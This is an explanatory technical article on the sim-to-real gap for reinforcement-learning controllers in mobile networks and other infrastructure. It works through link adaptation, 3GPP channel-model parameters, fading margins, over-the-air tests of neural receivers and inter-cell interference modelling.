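# The sim-to-real gap in safety-critical control of telecommunications and other infrastructure

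## Controllers trained in simulation and how a simulator can be wrong

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how well an automatic controller performs in the simulator where engineers trained it and how well it performs on the real system. The term comes from robotics and is now also used for infrastructure such as mobile-phone networks, traffic signals, power grids and cooling plants. These systems require constant small decisions, such as how densely to pack data into a radio signal or which light to turn green next, and researchers are training software to make those decisions in place of hand-written rules.

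A controller, also called a policy, is the rule that turns measurements of a system into actions on it. In much recent work, the controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (RL). The controller acts, a program scores the outcome, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions with good outcomes more likely. After enough rounds, the trained controller can outperform a hand-written one, at least in simulation.

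### Why training happens in a simulator

RL works by trial and error, and on live infrastructure the errors affect the public. An exploratory setting can drop calls, overload a power line or block a junction. Li, Thomas and colleagues (2022) note in *Sim2real for Reinforcement Learning Driven Next Generation Networks* that training typically takes millions of interactions. A simulator can run many copies of the system at once, faster than real time, and engineers can reset it after a disaster or use it to simulate events that are rare in the field.

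A simulator can supply training decisions much faster than some live networks. In the 5G test network described in *DRL-driven RAN Slicing Management* (Garcia-Fernandez, Vera-Soto and colleagues, 2026), the equipment reports its counters every five minutes. A controller that acted once per report would make 288 decisions a day in one cell and take more than nine years to make a million. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* (Demirel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 simulator-fed processes that each collected about 132 decisions a second, which makes a million in a little over three minutes. The controller in that paper handles a much faster task, which a live cell performs about every millisecond, so a live network could also supply enough decisions. But letting the controller explore there by trying untested actions could disrupt service for users.

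Recorded data from the live network do not solve this problem, because operators keep their settings within a narrow range that they trust. Bouton, Mitsioni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mobile Network Control with a World Model* that a model fitted to such records can become insensitive to actions and predict much the same future whatever setting the engineer proposes. Most cells also run idle or lightly loaded (*MobiWorld*, 2025), so a controller trained only on live data encounters few surges. Power grid records likewise come mostly from conditions where control matters less. According to *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), the best action far from the grid's limits is often to do nothing, while near an overload the quality of the decision is crucial.

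Simulation fills these holes, but with invented data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a network's simulator only approximates the network, whereas simulators of games, where RL had its early successes, are often faithful to the rules.

### Safety-critical control and service quality

Control is safety-critical when a bad action can injure people, wreck equipment or cut off a service that lives depend on. Power grids qualify because a local overload can trip a protective switch and shift current to other lines, which may then overload too, starting a cascading failure. Traffic signals also qualify because bad timing can cause collisions.

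It is less clear whether radio networks are safety-critical, because most bad settings there cause only a slow download or a dropped call. Telecom researchers use the term more loosely. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation*, Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues (2020) call the adjustment of antenna angles "safety-critical" because exploratory changes can seriously degrade the network's performance. *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the risk of degraded service had kept RL for antenna tilt out of live networks.

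Whether a radio control decision is safety-critical depends on the traffic the link carries. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues divided the capacity of one 5G cell between ordinary broadband and messages to and from vehicles. Their scoring rule penalizes the controller if any vehicle service exceeds its delay limit, and counts broadband throughput only when every vehicle service is within its limit. The same decision about capacity is therefore safety-critical for the car but a matter of convenience for someone streaming a film. Many radio studies report average throughput, which is weak evidence about the rare moments of poor service that matter to the car.

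### Link adaptation

One radio task is a good running example because it is simple to state, every mobile network performs it, and a standard rule already does it acceptably.

A mobile network consists of base stations, which are fixed radio sites, and user devices such as phones. Each base station serves one or more areas called cells. How much data a link can carry depends on its SINR, the ratio of the wanted signal's power to interference plus noise. Engineers measure SINR in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. The modulation and coding scheme (MCS) sets how many bits each radio symbol carries and how much redundancy protects them. A typical table has 28 schemes, numbered 0 to 27, and higher numbers carry more data per symbol but need a higher SINR. Link adaptation is the choice of MCS for each transmission. In 4G and 5G, transmission slots last between 0.0625 and 1 millisecond.

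*From Simulation to Reality* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a base station sends data to a phone. The base station first sends a known reference signal. The phone measures how well the signal arrives, rounds the result to a four-bit number called the channel quality indicator (CQI), and reports it back at intervals. The base station then picks an MCS and sends a block of data. The phone checks whether the block decoded correctly and replies with a single bit, an ACK for success or a NACK for failure. After a NACK the base station sends the block again, up to three more times in the 4G system that You, Zhou and colleagues built and up to four in the 5G system that Demirel and colleagues simulated. An MCS that is too low wastes capacity, while one that is too high raises the block error rate (BLER), the share of blocks that fail to decode.

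The usual method starts from a lookup table that assigns an MCS to each SINR. Since the SINR estimate may be stale or biased, a rule called outer-loop link adaptation (OLLA) adds a correction, the offset, before the lookup. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LOLLA*, give its update:

- after an ACK: new offset = old offset + step up
- after a NACK: new offset = old offset − step down

The offset settles where the expected rise equals the expected fall. If a share ε of blocks fails, that means (1 − ε) × step up = ε × step down, and hence

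ε = step up / (step up + step down).

With the default steps of 0.1 dB up and 1.0 dB down, one failure cancels ten successes, so ε = 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9.1%. The rule moves the link back towards this error rate from either side. At a 5% error rate, the offset rises by an average of 0.045 dB per block (0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 1.0), which shifts the choice towards denser schemes and more errors. At 20%, the offset falls by an average of 0.12 dB per block.

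That formula contains no model of the radio channel, so as long as conditions hold steady, OLLA reaches its target error rate on a live link whatever the buildings and the weather are like. A trained controller has to beat this self-correcting rule. However, OLLA can adapt slowly. If the SINR suddenly drops by 5 dB, five failures bring the offset down to match, but a 5 dB improvement takes fifty successes to exploit, and by then a moving phone may be somewhere else. A fixed error target is also a compromise, since the error rate that maximises throughput varies between 10% and 30% across environments, according to You and colleagues. A neural network can use far more information than OLLA's one bit of feedback per block. In Demirel and colleagues' simulations, their controller delivered roughly 20% more throughput than the standard method for fast-moving users, but it is unclear how much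 of such a gain survives outside the simulator.

### What the gap is

*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026) gives a textbook account of the standard RL vocabulary for such problems. The *state* describes the system at a given moment in enough detail to determine the probabilities of what comes next. The *action* is what the controller does. The *transition* is the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. The *reward* is a number that scores the step. The controller often receives only an *observation* of the state instead of the full state.

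In link adaptation, the state includes the exact condition of the channel, the interference from other cells and the data waiting to be sent. Wang and colleagues stress that the base station has no direct access to this state. It observes CQI reports, recent ACKs and NACKs, and its own past choices. The action is an MCS number. Demirel and colleagues treat the transmission of one data block, from the first attempt to success or abandonment, as an episode of one to five steps. The reward for a success is the spectral efficiency achieved (data delivered per unit of radio resource, counting the resources that earlier attempts used), and a failure on attempt *n* brings a penalty proportional to *n*.

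The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Write *J* for its expected value under a controller π:

J(π) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training searches for the controller with the highest *J* in the simulator. The sim-to-real gap of that controller is then

gap(π) = J(π) in the simulator − J(π) on the live system.

*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap more generally, allowing any measure of performance in place of the return, provided that the measure and the controller are the same in both environments. A positive gap means that the simulator overestimated the controller's performance. The gap does not measure how good the controller is, since one that performs equally badly in both environments has a gap of zero. A controller with a large gap may still outperform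 OLLA on the live network, which is the comparison that matters to an operator.

The idea of a sim-to-real gap came to radio research from robotics. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2020) surveyed methods for moving controllers from simulators to physical robots. Some robotics work defined the problem narrowly. In *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* (2020), the simulator and the real world differ only in their transitions. Li and colleagues applied the idea to mobile networks in 2022. Their main example was a camera-guided robot arm that fails when the real viewing angle, lighting or materials differ from those in the simulation, and they said wireless researchers had hardly discussed the problem.

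### Four places where the simulator can differ

Da and colleagues sort the causes of the gap into four kinds: observation, action, transition and reward. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a set of benchmark tests for traffic-signal control, defines these kinds most exactly. Both works come from a group at Arizona State University, so the scheme is one team's way of dividing the problem, but it is practical because each kind corresponds to something an engineer can check.

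An *observation gap* exists when the same state produces different measurements in the simulator and in the real system. A simulator can give the controller the exact current SINR, while a real base station receives a four-bit CQI that is averaged over the reporting period and out of date when it arrives. Demirel and colleagues add that phones from different makers may report different values for an identical channel. Road sensors can be worse. A signal controller can't distinguish a detector stuck at zero from an empty lane. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors in which a quarter reported nothing and the rest missed 29% of their measurements on average.

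An *action gap* occurs when the real system does not carry out a requested action as the simulator did. In radio controllers, computing time can cause this gap. You et al. measured about 0.5 milliseconds for their network to choose a modulation and coding scheme (MCS) and more than 5 milliseconds for a training update, while a slot lasts a millisecond or less. When the choice comes late, the base station reuses the previous MCS, although the phone may have moved to where the signal is different. At road junctions, the gap comes from the signal program, which enforces minimum green times and fixed sequences, whereas many simulators let the controller switch from any phase to any other. In the benchmark's version of a real junction, the lights do not change when the controller requests a forbidden switch.

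A *transition gap* means that the same state and the same executed action lead to different results in simulation and in reality. The simulator's formulas for how signals weaken and fluctuate may not match conditions on real streets, so that an MCS that succeeded nine times in ten during training succeeds less often in service. Sometimes designers introduce the difference knowingly. *Cells on Autopilot* (2026), which trains a controller for the settings that determine which cell a phone uses, left out signal loss from buildings during training to make the simulation faster. In traffic control, weather can create a transition gap. Al Rafi and colleagues' snow setting cuts the cars' acceleration from 2.6 to 0.5 metres per second squared and makes each driver half a second slower to start, so a green light that cleared the whole queue in the dry simulator will leave cars behind.

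The *reward gap* arises when the simulator scores a different goal from the real one. Demirel and colleagues warn that scoring link adaptation on spectral efficiency alone can lead to excessive retransmission, which lowers users' throughput once waiting time is counted. They penalize failures to prevent this. A road authority may care about exhaust emissions and near-collisions, while the training simulator computes only queues and delays. Defining the gap as the difference between the returns in the two environments doesn't work here, because the returns measure different things, and the simulator may be unable to compute the true objective. Al Rafi and colleagues therefore compare the controller with one they trained directly on the true objective.

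The four kinds of gap are hard to tell apart in practice. A late MCS choice is an action gap, but the operator sees a rise in failed blocks, which looks just like the effect of a badly modelled channel. Refitting the channel model would not fix the delay and could make an accurate model worse.

### Errors from the start and errors that come with time

A simulator that leaves out buildings is wrong from the start. Engineers can catch this kind of error before release by comparing the simulator's output with measurements, and one correction may be enough. A simulator can also become wrong through drift, when the network changes after the simulator was fitted to it. For example, a new office block may weaken the signal in a street, a neighbouring base station may come into service, or a popular new phone may report its CQI differently. Checks before release cannot detect these later changes,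 so Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* that simulator-trained controllers should come with runtime monitoring and a way to roll them back.

Demirel and colleagues list user movement, traffic load and channel conditions among the things that continually alter a radio network. Some of this variation is regular enough to build into training. Rush hour, for example, returns every weekday, so a simulator that omits it was incomplete from the start rather than outdated by drift.

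Li and colleagues tested how changed demand affects a controller that assigns radio units to a shared pool of processors. They trained the controller in a simulator, using user distributions from historical network data. After stopping the training, they confirmed that the controller still performed well in the simulator, then added random noise to the distribution of users. The reward dropped. The "real" environment in this test was the same simulator with noise added, so the size of the drop reflects the noise level the researchers chose. Finding out how far demand in a working network departs from its own history requires measurements from that network.

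## Checking the propagation model: path loss, shadowing and fading

A radio simulator has to work out how strong a signal reaches each phone. Most simulators do this by adding up terms in decibels:

received power = transmitted power + antenna gains − path loss + shadowing + fading

Path loss is the average weakening of the signal with distance. Shadowing is the slow variation around that average caused by obstacles. Fading is the fast variation that occurs when copies of the signal arrive by different routes and reinforce or cancel each other. An error in any of these terms creates a transition gap. For example, if the simulated signal is too weak, the controller may never try a denser MCS that would have worked in the real network.

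The formulas usually come from TR 38.901, a technical report by 3GPP, the body that writes the standards for mobile networks. The European standards institute ETSI published the current version, *Study on channel model for frequencies from 0.5 to 100 GHz*, in July 2026. Its main model is statistical. The user picks a type of place, such as a city street with low base stations ("urban micro"), a city with rooftop base stations ("urban macro"), an office or a factory, and the model generates random channels typical of it. This model doesn't map any real site, so fitting a simulator to one is a separate task, done by tracing rays through a 3D model or by learning from data.

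3GPP last overhauled the model in Release 19. *Overview of 3GPP Release 19 Study on Channel Modeling Enhancements* (Poddar, Gold and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 80% of the data behind the older version came from below 6 GHz or above 24 GHz, while 6G is likely to use the frequencies in between. Companies and universities contributed new measurements between December 2023 and June 2025. As a result, 3GPP added a suburban scenario and a realistic handset antenna model, which can account for the user's hand and head, and revised the model's values for how widely echoes spread in delay and angle in cities.

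3GPP left the existing path-loss formulas unchanged. It considered the formulas for urban micro, office, rural and factory scenarios validated, but the urban macro data were too few and too inconsistent to show whether that formula needed changing. According to a note in the ETSI document, support for the rural formula above 7 GHz comes from only one measurement campaign, at 24 GHz.

### Path loss

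The standard form is the log-distance formula:

PL(d) = PL(d₀) + 10 n log₁₀(d / d₀)

Here d₀ is a reference distance, often 1 metre, and n is the path-loss exponent. In free space n is 2, so the loss grows by 20 dB for every tenfold increase in distance. For the urban micro scenario, with d in metres, the frequency f in GHz and the phone 1.5 metres above the ground, the model uses

- clear path: PL = 32.4 + 21 log₁₀(d) + 20 log₁₀(f)
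- blocked path: PL = 22.4 + 35.3 log₁₀(d) + 21.3 log₁₀(f), or the clear-path value if that is larger.

The path loss exponent is 2.1 when the path is clear and 3.53 when it is blocked. For a 10-metre mast at 3.5 GHz, the clear-path exponent rises to 4 beyond a breakpoint at 210 metres.

A small error in the exponent has a large effect at long range. Suppose the true exponent is 3.5, the simulator uses 3.0, and both start from the same loss at 1 metre. Since log₁₀(500) = 2.699, the additional loss by 500 metres is

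- in the simulator: 30 × 2.699 = 81.0 dB
- in reality: 35 × 2.699 = 94.5 dB.

The simulated phone receives 13.5 dB too much power, a factor of 22. Interference is calculated with the same formula, so the error in SINR can be smaller. With its default steps, OLLA would need 14 failed blocks to correct an error of 13.5 dB, and 135 successful blocks to correct an equal error in the opposite direction. A controller trained in this simulation, however, will have had little training on the weak links found in the outer parts of the real cell, because the simulated signal there was far too strong.

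The size of the error depends on where the two curves meet. If the engineer had matched the simulator to reality at 100 metres instead of 1 metre, the same wrong exponent would cause an error of only 5 × log₁₀(5) = 3.5 dB at 500 metres. Measurements near the middle of the cell are therefore very useful, even if they don't determine the slope precisely.

When the path is clear, measured path loss exponents are mostly close to the model's. *Wideband Channel Measurements in the Lower FR3 Band (6–12 GHz)* (Rauf, Umra and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from 135 positions in a production hall at Ruhr University Bochum, up to 18 metres from the transmitter. The exponents ranged from 1.87 to 2.12, compared with 2.15 in the factory model, and the fitted curves stayed within about 2 dB of that model. *Omnidirectional UMi Path Loss Models for 3GPP Extension Above 100 GHz* (Rappaport, 2026) also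 reports exponents close to 3GPP's for city streets, using data from 6.75 to 142 GHz.

Agreement with the 3GPP model in one factory hall does not guarantee agreement in another. Rauf and colleagues compare their results with an earlier campaign in a different factory, which measured five clear links of 9 to 38 metres at 6.75 GHz and found a path-loss exponent of 1.64. At 38 metres, that fit gives about 7 dB less loss than the 3GPP formula. Part of the difference may come from the equipment, because both campaigns used directional antennas, while the model assumes antennas that receive equally from all directions.

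The model fits blocked paths less well. In an office, *Validation of 3GPP TR 38.901 Indoor Hotspot Path Loss Model* (2025) found a path loss exponent of 3.6 at 6.75 GHz, close to the model's 3.83.

At 16.95 GHz the measured exponent was only 2.8, so the standard formula adds about 10 dB too much loss for every tenfold increase in distance. The model's optional office formula, with an exponent of 3.19, is closer to the measurement at that frequency.

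The fitting method can also mislead. To fit an exponent, an engineer averages out the fast fading at each position, subtracts the free-space loss at 1 metre and finds the line through that point with the smallest squared error. In Bochum, Rauf and colleagues moved the transmitter behind an industrial robot and measured 30 blocked positions. When they forced the line through the 1-metre point, the exponent was 3.11 to 3.25. When they fitted the starting point too, the exponent fell to between 2.00 and 2.25. The robot had added a large, nearly fixed loss, which the forced fit represented as a steeper slope. Extrapolating the steeper line from 10 to 100 metres would overstate the loss by about 10 dB.

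### Clear paths, blocked paths and walls

Before it can apply a path-loss formula, the simulator must decide whether the path is clear. It does this at random, with a line-of-sight probability that falls with distance. For urban micro, the probability is 1 up to 18 metres and beyond that

P = 18/d + exp(−d/36) × (1 − 18/d)

This gives a 52% chance of a clear path at 50 metres, 23% at 100 metres and 9% at 200 metres. At 100 metres and 3.5 GHz, the path loss is 85.3 dB on a clear path and 104.6 dB on a blocked one. If the simulator draws the wrong one, the signal is therefore off by 19 dB, more than the error in the exponent caused at 500 metres.

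The timing of changes in a link's state also matters if the controller learns from sequences of events. In ETSI's basic procedure, the simulator draws each link's state independently, so two phones side by side can get opposite states. An optional "spatial consistency" procedure makes neighbouring positions agree and lets the state change as a phone moves. Without it, a link can keep one state for a whole training episode, and the controller is never trained on a signal that drops 19 dB within a few steps as a pedestrian turns a corner.

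Little evidence supports these line-of-sight probabilities. In Poddar and colleagues' list of Release 19 contributions, line-of-sight probability appears only among simulation results, and 3GPP derived the new suburban formula from ray tracing. With a 35-metre mast and a phone at 1.5 metres, changing that formula's vegetation setting from none to dense cuts the chance of a clear path at 200 metres by nearly half. An engineer can check the setting against a map or by walking round the site.

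Anyone running the model must also choose the mix of low-loss and high-loss buildings. The outer wall of a low-loss building is 70% concrete and 30% ordinary glass, while that of a high-loss building is 70% metal-coated glass and 30% concrete. At 3.5 GHz, the model's formulas give a loss of about 12.7 dB through the first wall and 27.5 dB through the second. ETSI leaves the mix open because coated glass is more common in some countries than in others and is spreading with energy-saving rules. For indoor users, this choice can affect signal loss more than all the differences in path-loss exponent above.

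Single objects can also weaken the signal. The robot in Bochum added about 20 dB of loss at 2.5 metres, right behind it, and about 10 dB at the farthest positions, where reflections from the walls filled in the shadow. The extra loss averaged 10.3 dB at 6.5 GHz and 13.0 dB at 11.5 GHz, a rise that diffraction theory predicts. A simulator checked at one frequency can therefore still mispredict blockage loss at another.

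### Shadowing

Two phones at the same distance, both with blocked paths, still receive different power. The model represents this with a random term in decibels, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Because the decibel is a logarithmic unit, engineers call this log-normal shadowing. With σ = 7.8 dB, the signal is more than 7.8 dB weaker than the path-loss formula predicts at about one position in six, and more than 15.6 dB weaker at about one in 44.

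Shadowing changes gradually as a phone moves. The correlation between two points a distance Δx apart is

R(Δx) = exp(−Δx / d_cor)

where d_cor is the correlation distance, at which the correlation has fallen to 37%. The main constants in the current version are:

| Scenario | Path | Exponent n | σ (dB) | d_cor (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban micro | clear | 2.1 | 4 | 10 |
| Urban micro | blocked | 3.53 | 7.8 | 13 |
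| Urban macro | clear | 2.2 | 4 | 37 |
| Urban macro | blocked | 3.91 | 6 | 50 |
| Office | clear | 1.73 | 3 | 10 |
| Office | blocked | 3.83 | 8.0 | 6 |
| Factory | clear | 2.15 | 4.3 | 10 |
| Factory | blocked | 2.19–3.57 | 4.0–7.2 | 10 |

Measurements support the general pattern that blocked paths vary more than clear ones. *Measurement-Based FR3 Urban Macrocell Channel Characterization and Coverage Analysis* (2026) reports this pattern in a city at 6 to 18 GHz. The exact values of σ are less certain. A 2024 3GPP working draft called the evidence on whether to update them inconclusive. One contributor had taken measurements in offices from 6.75 to 73 GHz and found discrepancies below 0.3 dB on clear paths and below 2 dB on blocked ones.

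The largest discrepancy comes from the Bochum hall, where σ on clear paths was 1.4 to 1.7 dB instead of the model's 4.3 dB. Rauf and colleagues attribute this to their use of horn antennas pointed at each other, which shut out most reflections. The result shows that the model's σ is too large for a link with narrow, aligned beams, but not that it is wrong for an ordinary phone. To cover 95% of positions, a designer allows a margin of 1.645σ, which is 7.1 dB with the model's value and at most 2.9 dB with the measured ones. A controller trained with the larger spread would learn to be more cautious than such a link requires.

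The correlation distance of shadowing determines how quickly signal reports become outdated as a device moves. A pedestrian at 1.5 metres per second covers a correlation distance of 13 metres in about nine seconds, and a car at 50 km/h covers it in about one. If the simulator's distance is too long, the signal changes too slowly in training and the controller can learn to rely on outdated reports. Release 19 offers little help in checking this distance. Poddar and colleagues list no contribution on it, and the ETSI tables, which mark the values that 3GPP revised or reconsidered, do not mark it. An operator can estimate it from a drive test by subtracting the fitted path loss and measuring how quickly the correlation between remaining values falls as the distance between them grows.

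### Fading and the margin for rare outages

Fading happens over centimetres. If many reflected copies arrive and none dominates, engineers use the Rayleigh model. Let p be the weakest power that the receiver can decode, divided by the mean power. The probability of an outage, meaning that the power falls below this level, is then

outage = 1 − exp(−p)

If one path dominates, they use the Rician model, whose K-factor is the power of the dominant path divided by the power of all the others. With x = (K + 1) p, the outage probability is

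outage = exp(−K) × the sum over j = 0, 1, 2, … of (Kʲ / j!) × [1 − exp(−x)(1 + x + … + xʲ / j!)]

A designer protects a link with a fade margin, the number of decibels by which the mean power exceeds the weakest usable power. With K = 10, a link that may fail only once in 100,000 packets needs a margin of about 19.2 dB. That margin gives p = 10^(−1.92) = 0.0120 and x = 0.132. The first five terms of the sum are 0.1239, 0.0801, 0.0175, 0.0019 and 0.0001, which add up to 0.2235. Multiplying by exp(−10) = 0.0000454 gives an outage probability of 0.0000101, or 1 in 99,000.

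If the dominant path is missing on the real site, so that the fading is Rayleigh with the same mean power, the same margin gives p = 1 − exp(−0.0120) = 1.2%, about 1,200 times the target. Meeting the target of p = 0.00001 would take a margin of 50 dB. The simulator could therefore predict the mean power exactly and still underestimate the required margin by 31 dB.

In the 3GPP model's factory scenario, K on clear paths has a mean of 7 dB and a standard deviation of 8 dB, so only about 35% of those links reach a K of 10 (10 dB). About one in six falls below −1 dB, where the required margin is back up to 49 dB. An engineer who tests a controller only at the average K will miss the links that need the most margin.

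Eggers, Angjelichinoski and Popovski (2017), in *Wireless Channel Modeling Perspectives for Ultra-Reliable Low Latency Communications*, asked what the usual fading models imply for such rare events. They cite a 3GPP target of one error in 100,000 for a 32-byte packet that must arrive within a millisecond, and targets of one in a million for smart grids and one in a billion for factory automation. For most of the models, they showed that the outage probability far out in the tail follows a simple power law:

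outage ≈ α pᵝ

For both Rayleigh and Rician fading β is 1, so cutting the outage probability by another factor of ten requires another 10 dB of margin. The shortcut is accurate only when the outage probability is low enough. For K = 10 and the target above, it gives a margin of 17.0 dB, but the full formula gives an outage probability of about 1 in 45,000 at that margin, more than twice what the target allows.

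Nobody can tell from ordinary measurements which tail is the right one. Eggers and colleagues point out that researchers developed the standard models for systems with bit error rates of one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and that there was little experimental evidence at ultra-reliable levels. In one of their examples, three waves arrive with amplitudes 1, 0.7850 and 0.2109. The two weaker waves add up to slightly less than the strongest, so they can never cancel it completely, and no fade goes deeper than about 50 dB below the mean. Raising the weaker amplitudes by less than 1%, to 0.7914 and 0.2126, makes complete cancellation possible, and the outage curve then continues downwards at the Rayleigh slope. The two channels differ markedly only at fades deeper than 40 dB.

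Path-loss campaigns are especially poor at capturing such fades because their methods remove them. At each position, Rauf and colleagues averaged the power over a 1 GHz band, which cancels out the fast fading, and they kept people and moving objects out of the area. This is the right way to measure a path-loss exponent, but it leaves no record of the moments when an ultra-reliable link would fail. Some researchers have since tried to model the tail directly with extreme-value statistics, as in *Wireless Channel Modeling Based on Extreme Value Theory for Ultra-Reliable Communications* (2020), but they still need enough extreme events to fit the model.

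Ultra-reliable links rely on several antennas or frequencies not all fading at once, because no operator would raise the power 100,000-fold to provide 50 dB of margin. If two antennas fade independently under the Rayleigh model and the receiver uses the stronger signal, the outage is about p² and the required margin drops to 25 dB. The independence assumption also needs checking on site, because a person who steps in front of both antennas weakens both signals.

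### Movement and echoes

Movement makes the fading change over time. A phone moving at speed v sees frequency shifts of up to

f_D = v / λ

where λ is the wavelength, 8.6 centimetres at 3.5 GHz. This is the maximum Doppler shift. A common rule of thumb puts the coherence time, over which the channel stays roughly the same, at 0.42 / f_D. For a pedestrian at 1.5 metres per second, the shift is 17.5 Hz and the coherence time 24 milliseconds. For a car at 30 metres per second they are 350 Hz and 1.2 milliseconds. A channel report that is five milliseconds old still describes the pedestrian's channel but tells the base station little about the car's fast fading.

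The simplified channels in TR 38.901 use a standard Doppler pattern (the Jakes spectrum), which assumes that echoes arrive evenly from all horizontal directions and that only the phone moves. For a phone lying on a table, the formula gives a Doppler shift of zero and a channel that doesn't change over time, although people and vehicles moving nearby would make a real channel fluctuate.

Echoes also arrive at different times. A tapped delay line (TDL) is a list of echoes, each with a delay, an average power and a type of fading. ETSI gives five TDL profiles. TDL-A, B and C represent blocked paths, and TDL-D and E represent clear ones. TDL-A, for example, has 23 echoes, and the last is about a thousand times weaker than the strongest. The user scales the delays by choosing a delay spread, which measures how far apart in time the echoes arrive. Suggested values run from 10 to 1,000 nanoseconds.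 The whole frequency band fades together when the spread is short, but when it is long, some frequencies fade while others stay strong, which changes how a single MCS performs across the band.

TDL-D and TDL-E have unusually mild fading. Their first paths have K-factors of 13.3 and 22 dB, compared with a mean of 9 dB for line-of-sight links in the same document's urban scenarios. A controller trained only on these two models will have been exposed to hardly any deep fades.

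Measured delay spread can also differ from the model by a large factor. For a hall with the dimensions of the Bochum hall, the 3GPP factory formulas give a median of about 40 nanoseconds on clear paths and 43 on blocked ones. Rauf and colleagues measured averages of about 5 and 25 nanoseconds. Their directional antennas again explain much of the difference. Release 19 left the factory values unchanged because the evidence was inconclusive.

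### Over-the-air tests of receivers that trained on simulated channels

The most direct evidence of how much these mismatches matter to a neural network comes from neural receivers, which estimate the transmitted bits from a distorted radio signal. A conventional receiver instead estimates the channel from known reference signals and then reverses its effect with a fixed formula.

Luostari, Korpi and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting to Reality*, trained many versions of the neural receiver DeepRx, each on different 3GPP channels, and tested them all on real signals at 434 MHz. The transmitter stood outdoors on a six-metre tower. Someone carried the receiving antenna through the rooms of a single-storey building with a steel roof, first walking, then running while swinging the antenna.

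The network's performance depended heavily on its training channel. Versions trained on TDL-A, B or C, or on the full urban models, made fewer bit errors than the conventional receiver, but those trained on TDL-D or E did worse than it at high SINR. The team also tried 3GPP's clustered delay line (CDL) models, which add the directions of the echoes. Training on CDL-B or C worked well, but training on CDL-A did not. Versions trained on the two clear-path CDL models also performed poorly, even though their training had seemed to converge. Some versions barely beat random guessing. The paper presents these losses as error curves and does not convert them into decibels.

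The receiver trained on the broadest mix, a random choice among all the TDL and CDL profiles, did as well at the real site as the best single-profile versions, and nobody had to know in advance which profile suited the building. Its success may be partly due to longer training, which ran for up to 150,000 rounds, compared with about 50,000 for most of the others. The real site was also not entirely new to any of the receivers, because the team monitored their progress on 500 transmissions recorded there and stopped the training by hand.

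At walking pace, receivers trained at simulated speeds below 3 metres per second did worse than those trained at higher speeds, and a range of 0 to 30 metres per second worked best. If the simulator had reproduced the building faithfully, training at the matching speed should have worked well. Luostari and colleagues suggest that the simulation left out some real conditions and that the higher speeds made up for this by producing more varied channels. For delay spread, values close to the real 105 nanoseconds did help, though a range from 50 to 5,000 nanoseconds did about as well.

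A later test is less favourable to the standard channels. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a … Neural Receiver*, compared three receivers in an L-shaped corridor at 3.3 GHz. One was conventional, one was a neural receiver that had trained on 3GPP channels, and one was a neural receiver that had trained on 28,671 simulated channels from a 3D model of that same corridor. They measured the data rate from the user's device to the base station at five positions, and reported all three rates for these:

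| Position | Conventional (Mb/s) | Trained on 3GPP channels (Mb/s) | Trained on the corridor model (Mb/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, clear path | 15.5 | 9.5 | 23.9 |
| 4, round the corner | 4.1 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| 5, blocked path | 3.4 | 0 | 3.7 |

At all three positions, the network trained on standard channels did worse than the fixed formula it was meant to replace, and at position 5 it delivered nothing. The corridor model may not account for all of the difference between the two networks, because Chen and colleagues trained their own receiver in three stages with additional supervision, while the 3GPP version was an existing receiver that they used unchanged. A fair comparison would use the same training procedure for both sets of channels. Still, the test shows that a working neural receiver can perform worse than a conventional one on a real link, which a simulation on 3GPP channels alone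 could have missed. *Site-Specific Finetuning of Neural Receivers with Real-World 5G NR Measurements* (2026) also warns about purely synthetic evaluation, and instead uses signals recorded from commercial phones at ETH Zurich.

A receiver decodes whatever arrives, and its mistakes do not change the channel. A link-adaptation controller chooses the MCS, and each choice affects which blocks fail, what the base station must resend and what feedback the controller receives next. Its errors can therefore build up in a way that a receiver's cannot, and the rates in the table do not predict how much performance a controller would lose. The receiver tests give a clearer view of one cause of such losses, because the receivers within each test faced the same radio conditions and could not influence them. The results mainly reflect how well each method coped with the real channel. A link-adaptation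 controller trained on the same 3GPP profiles starts with the same mismatch between those profiles and the real channel, and its conventional baseline is OLLA.

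## Checking interference, traffic and equipment timing

A propagation model gives the strength of the wanted signal and of the signals that leak in from other cells. The simulator has to model separately when those other cells transmit, which depends on how much data their users want and how their base stations share out the spectrum. It also has to model the time that phones and base stations take to measure, report and decide. Errors in these parts can change the SINR as much as a wall does, and they can come and go within milliseconds.

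### How simulators represent other cells

A cell divides its frequency band into resource blocks, and a program called the scheduler decides which phone gets which blocks in each time slot. When two neighbouring cells transmit on the same block at the same time, each interferes with the other's phones.

Many simulators treat neighbouring cells as full-buffer cells, which always have data to send and use every resource block in every slot. This is easy to program and gives the worst case. Others replace the neighbours with Gaussian noise of a fixed average power. Variations in the noise average out over a data block, so the controller trains on nearly constant interference. The most realistic simulators run the neighbours as working cells with their own schedulers and bursty traffic. This takes far more computing because each neighbour has its own users, queues and link adaptation.

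*A First Look at Inter-Cell Interference in the Wild* (Ding, Pi and Chen, 2025) measured interference at 1,389 places on a campus with 132 4G cells and 197 5G cells. Every cell had at least one neighbour that interfered with it. Simultaneous recordings of two neighbouring 4G cells showed that both filled their resource blocks from the lowest frequency upwards. Even with both cells using less than 20% of their blocks, more than 64% of the blocks that one cell used collided with the other's. If the cells had picked blocks at random, less than 20% would have collided, so a simulator that scatters light traffic evenly over the band would underestimate collisions by a factor of three or more. The 64% comes from a single pair of cells, but the study found the same filling order in urban and rural areas.

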